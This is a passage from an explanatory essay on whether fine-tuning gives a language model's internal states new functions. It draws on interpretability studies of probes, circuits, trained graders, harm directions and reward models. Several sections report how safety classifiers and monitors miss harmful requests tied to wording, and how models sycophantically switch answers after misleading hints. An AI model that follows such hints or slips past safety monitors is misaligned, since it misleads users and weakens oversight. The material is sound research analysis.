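At regular intervals during training, Jin and Rinard trained probes to predict three facts from the hidden states as the model wrote each command: which way the robot would be facing, how far it would be from its starting point, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. In the second half of training, the probes' accuracy rose almost in step with the share of the model's programs that were correct, and a straight line relating the two accounted for 82% to 90% of the variation, depending on the type of probe. This is what one would expect if the model developed these states because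 they help it write correct programs. But many things improve together during training, and Jin and Rinard did not alter the hidden states to see whether the programs got worse.

The researchers did test how much of the result came from the probes. The hidden states might contain only a list of the commands so far, and a probe might learn for itself what the commands do. So they gave the commands new meanings, worked out where the same programs would now take the robot, and trained new probes to predict this from the original hidden states. If the states only listed commands, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the real ones. The table gives the probes' accuracy at the end of training.

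| Type of probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Small network, one layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Small network, two layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Swapping left and right is the fairer control, because it mostly produces a mirror image of the robot's real path, which should be about as hard to work out. The resulting gap was small, but it grew as the model got better at writing programs. It was also smaller for the more powerful probes, which can compute more of the answer themselves. Part of the gap may exist because the prompt included the final grids. These match the real meanings but not the altered ones, so a probe could use them to predict where the robot was near the end of a program.

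The experiment is still fairly good evidence that prediction training can produce states about something the text never describes. Which command comes next in a correct program depends on what the commands do, just as the legal moves in Othello depend on the board. Even before fine-tuning, a model with this history might have states that match the task of checking Karel programs. Text about dangerous requests is much more loosely connected to danger, so the result is weaker evidence about filters.

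### A thin layer over an old ability

Fine-tuning could replace what a model has learned or redirect it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small models whose abilities they controlled. In the main experiment, they trained a model to count letters in strings, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count b. In some fine-tuning sets, every string contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could get every answer right by counting the a's and adding one.

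The model seems to have kept counting a's and adjusted the result by one when b had been very rare in its earlier training, at one counting example in a thousand. After fine-tuning, it counted b's well only in strings where the two counts had the same difference of one. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it with a small learning rate, they could restore much of its ability to count a's by removing 5 to 15 neurons. Linear probes could still read the number of a's from its hidden states. They call the added part a wrapper, meaning a small change on top of an ability that remains largely intact. The model learned to count b's properly if b had been common in the earlier training and at least some fine-tuning strings broke the pattern.

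A danger filter could go wrong in the same way. If danger and alarming wording nearly always occur together in its fine-tuning data, the model may keep an old state that tracks wording and add a short rule that uses it to reach a verdict. On Shea's account, the old state could still acquire the function of indicating danger, but only if the new feedback helped preserve it.

It is hard to tell whether the new feedback kept it in place, because old abilities can survive when a model no longer uses them. Jain and colleagues retrained models that had stopped counting a's to count them again. The models recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps if b had been common in the earlier training, and in about 3,000 if it had been rare. A comparison model that had first learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a's perfectly, even with a larger learning rate.

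They found something similar in models that write simple English stories. The models first learned to write stories with plot twists, then were trained to stop including twists. One method reduced twists to 12% of stories, the same share as in a comparison model that had never trained on stories with twists. The researchers then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, twists appeared in 56% of stories from the model that had learned them before, compared with 31% from the comparison model. The feedback may have helped to preserve the old state here, since a model might need to recognise a twist to avoid it. That explanation doesn't obviously apply to the counting models, so a state surviving fine-tuning is weak evidence that fine-tuning gave it a function.

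### A strengthened mechanism

Fine-tuning can also improve an ability without replacing the components that produce it. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave models statements placing seven objects in labelled boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F", and asked what one box contained. They looked for the attention heads responsible. Each layer's attention term has several heads working in parallel, and each head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones.

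The researchers found 72 heads in Meta's Llama-7B that were enough for the model to answer as accurately as it did when whole, even with all the other heads neutralised. Such a set of components is called a circuit. Some of these heads locate the right box in the text, and others fetch the object from that place. The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

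| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, original 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing further | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations with users | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with restricted changes to the weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, with all weights free to change | 82% | 72% |

Guessing would give 14%, and random sets of the same number of heads scored almost nothing. When the researchers ran a new search on the two arithmetic models, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original circuit's heads, with the same division of roles. They also copied the output of the fetching heads from an arithmetic model into Llama-7B as it processed the same text. This raised Llama-7B to the arithmetic model's accuracy, so Llama-7B could use the improved states without retraining.

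Neither Goat nor FLoat was fine-tuned on boxes, so their fine-tuning can't have favoured a state *because* it tracked the contents of boxes. It may have strengthened the heads because arithmetic also requires tracking which item belongs where. In that case the heads' function would be more general, and the box task would match it as a special case. Prakash and colleagues did not test whether the same heads help with arithmetic.

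Llama-7B was already right about two-thirds of the time before fine-tuning, which may be why fine-tuning needed to change so little. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used maths problems that its models initially did badly, such as continuing a sequence or finding a least common multiple. Fine-tuning mostly kept the same components in the circuits, but the connections between components changed two to three times as much as the components themselves. So an old component can start sending its information somewhere new. Millikan's theory requires both the component and the parts that read it to have adjusted to the new feedback. If they have, the case for a new function is stronger than if a wrapper only reads an unchanged state.

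### Trained graders and prompted models

Few studies examine the internal activity of both a trained grader and the model it came from. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) examined Themis, a grader fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B, and used the untuned model as a control. They asked GPT-4o to insert particular errors, such as a wrong name or tense, into news summaries. They then replaced parts of the grader's internal activity for the altered summary with the corresponding activity for the clean one, to see which replacements restored the original rating.

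In Themis, attention in layers 13 to 15 carried information about the error to the end of the prompt. Later layers turned it into a rating, which became readable at layer 26 of 32. The untuned model moved the information in much the same way, but its rating became readable at layer 28. The other main change from training the model as a grader was that the small MLP networks in the lower layers almost stopped contributing at the end of the prompt. So most of the route from an error to a rating existed before this training.

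This makes it more plausible that a prompted model already has states suited to grading. But a shared route can carry different content, and because an inserted error usually makes text less predictable as well as worse, the route might carry information about predictability rather than quality. Vasava and Jiang also kept only the pairs in which the error changed the rating, so their results describe how graders process errors they detect and don't explain why they miss others.

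Training for the same job can have quite different effects on behaviour. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared two trained graders with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the prompted model they were both based on. On a measure of inconsistent verdicts, where lower is better, the prompted model scored 0.530. M-Prometheus-3B scored 0.245, but JudgeLRM-3B scored 0.515 and was more inconsistent than the prompted model on questions of fact. Greater consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that a grader is judging quality, because a grader that responded only to length could also be perfectly consistent.

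Better verdicts don't necessarily require new internal states. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a part of the model that contributes to judgments in several answer formats, followed by a separate part for each format. Training could improve a grader by changing only the format-specific parts. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports that probes on frozen graders could beat the graders' own verdicts, though not on two benchmarks where the grader scored answers one at a time against a rubric.

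### Where susceptibility to hints comes from

Chae et al. and Xu et al. found that labels and reviewers' opinions can shift a grader's score. Some of this susceptibility may predate chat training. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that answer a multiple-choice question correctly but switch to a wrong option after a hint such as "I think the answer is B." In three of the five models, resetting eight attention heads reversed 69% to 92% of these switches. When the researchers copied the base model's weights for such heads into the chat model, it followed hints about as often as before, so the heads already worked in much the same way before chat training.

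Chat training did affect when the model used these heads. Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary examples of assistant replies made it follow hints in chat format about as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. None of the 200 examples contained a hint, so this training can't have rewarded following hints. The change was a side effect, so it gives the heads no new function on the selected-function view, although earlier prediction training may have given them one.

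In the models that Gupta and colleagues followed, the last stage of training used reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could verify as correct, yet misleading hints became more influential in 12 of 13 comparisons. Rewarding correct answers can therefore also strengthen a model's response to something else. The researchers traced much of this change to attention in six middle layers. When they swapped the attention patterns in those layers between the versions of a model from before and after this stage, each version moved 61% to 73% of the way to the other's susceptibility to suggested answers.

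These results may not transfer fully to graders that write out their assessments, because the eight heads played only a modest role in free-form answers. Still, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also found that a base model and its chat version shared seven of the ten strongest early heads involved in agreeing with users. The chat model's ten strongest had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. This resembles the strengthening that Prakash and colleagues found, except that here a bias grew stronger.

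### Harm directions after further training

For danger filters, the closest evidence comes from comparing the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests before and after further training. If v and w are the two directions, each scaled to length 1, then the angle θ between them satisfies

v · w = cos θ

The product is 1 when the direction has not changed and 0 when the new direction is perpendicular to the old one. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found that base models already have such a direction. Chat training turned it by 17° to 39° in three of four model families, which corresponds to products of about 0.96 to 0.78.

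In Gemma 3 the direction turned by 73°, for a product of 0.29. Even this is far from a random change, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a product of about 0.016 in size. With false alarms limited to 1%, the share of harmful requests caught by a probe using the old direction fell from 75.1% to 17.5%. But a direction fitted to the retrained model still separated the two kinds of request with an AUC above 96%, so the information had survived in a different form.

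A shift in a direction does not show that feedback about harm changed a state about harm. The paper notes that its directions detect harmful intent but may not be what the model uses. It also reports that ShieldGemma, a model trained as a safety classifier, separated harmful from harmless requests less well than these directions did. Because that comparison is between different models with different training, it can't show how safety training changed ShieldGemma's states.

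Two studies of chat models suggest that the kind of feedback matters. In *DataShield* (2026), fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, yet their hidden states still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), fine-tuning on harmful examples rotated directions related to harmfulness by 54.4° on average. The first result is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning leaves an internal state unchanged when the new task does not involve it. The two studies used different measures, so this is not a controlled comparison.

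Even a model trained specifically as a safety classifier may have internal states that don't fully match that task. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that one such classifier's internal representation of harm still depended partly on how explicit the wording was. The paper also found that further training with labels independent of wording greatly reduced the classifier's misses.

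### Reward models with different origins

Reward models are the most thorough example of retraining. They also allow a cleaner comparison than most graders do, because researchers can train models with different origins on the same preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this with models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

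They began with ten leading reward models that other developers had trained. For prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they recorded each model's score for every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. In earlier work with this method, a reward model based on Gemma had scored versions of "Love" highest, while one based on Llama had scored "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

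The new study used 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

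The same contrast appeared in the probabilities that the original language models gave to these words, even before chat training. To compare chat versions of Gemma and Llama directly, Christian and colleagues treated the difference between them as if it were itself a reward. If Gemma gives a word the probability p and Llama gives it q, the word's score is

½(p + q) × ln(q / p)

The logarithm is positive when Llama gives the word a higher probability than Gemma does. Multiplying by the average probability keeps very rare tokens from dominating the results. For example, if Gemma gave "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gave it 0.3, the score would be 0.2 × ln 3, or about 0.22. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models. The models had between 1 and 70 billion weights.

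The researchers then trained their own reward models from small chat versions of Gemma and Llama, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference judgments, the gap between the two reward models narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed. In experiments with a second collection of judgments, it took roughly 100,000 to largely overcome the difference. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from both after that many. Another team's Gemma and Llama reward models had a large gap after more than 630,000 judgments, but that team deliberately preserved the original models' ability to write text, which may also have preserved their preferences.

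The way reward models learn may help to explain why so much survives. Suppose the model scores the preferred answer r₁ and the rejected one r₂. The usual loss is

ln(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores in pairs that people have compared. If those pairs contain little evidence about whether raters value freedom more than love, training puts little pressure on the model to change how it ranks the two. The pressure also fades once the preferred answer scores higher. When the scores are equal, the loss falls at a rate of 0.5 per extra point of difference, but when the preferred answer leads by 5 points, the rate is only about 0.007.

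On the selected-function view, the inherited part of the score is poor evidence of a state that represents human preference. Both reward models were trained on the same labels, so the labels can't explain why they ranked the words differently. Other parts of the score may be better evidence. Where additional judgments brought the two models closer together, raters' feedback evidently changed something that affected the score, and this could give that part the function of tracking preference. The result does not mean that every reward model's score for every answer depends on the model it was built from. The prompt "What is the greatest thing ever?" has no correct answer, and preference data may contain much more information about whether a solution works or a reply is rude.

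Christian and colleagues measured reward models' scores rather than their hidden states, so the inherited difference could lie in the states or in how the final layer converts them to scores. They call for work on how reward models inherit values internally. Most of their tests used one-word answers, although longer answers in their earlier work followed the same pattern.

### Comparisons that are missing

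None of these experiments follows one state from its origin in prediction training to its use in a filter or grader. Researchers often compare prompted, probed and retrained models by their accuracy, as McKenzie and colleagues did for high-stakes conversations. Comparing accuracy can identify the most useful method, but it can't show whether retraining created a state about the new task, kept an old one or only added a wrapper.

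A more informative experiment would start with three copies of a chat model that has a hidden state affecting its verdicts about danger. Researchers would train one copy on requests labelled for danger and another on the same requests labelled for alarming wording, including enough requests for which the two labels disagree. They would train the third for equally long on an unrelated task, such as translation. If the state survived in the copy trained on danger labels but faded in the other two, feedback about danger probably preserved it. If it survived equally well in the translation copy, its survival under danger labels would be little evidence that this feedback preserved it.

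Researchers could also damage the state before training and test whether training on danger labels repairs it. Repair would be better evidence that the state has a new function than its survival through training would be, particularly if training on wording labels did not also repair it.

The same design would suit graders and reward models. Researchers could train one copy of a physics grader to judge whether answers are correct and another to predict which answers people find convincing, then use interventions to test whether the two copies rely on different internal states. A comparison of reward models would also need several base models, because the work on Gemma and Llama shows that different base models can keep different preferences after training on identical feedback.
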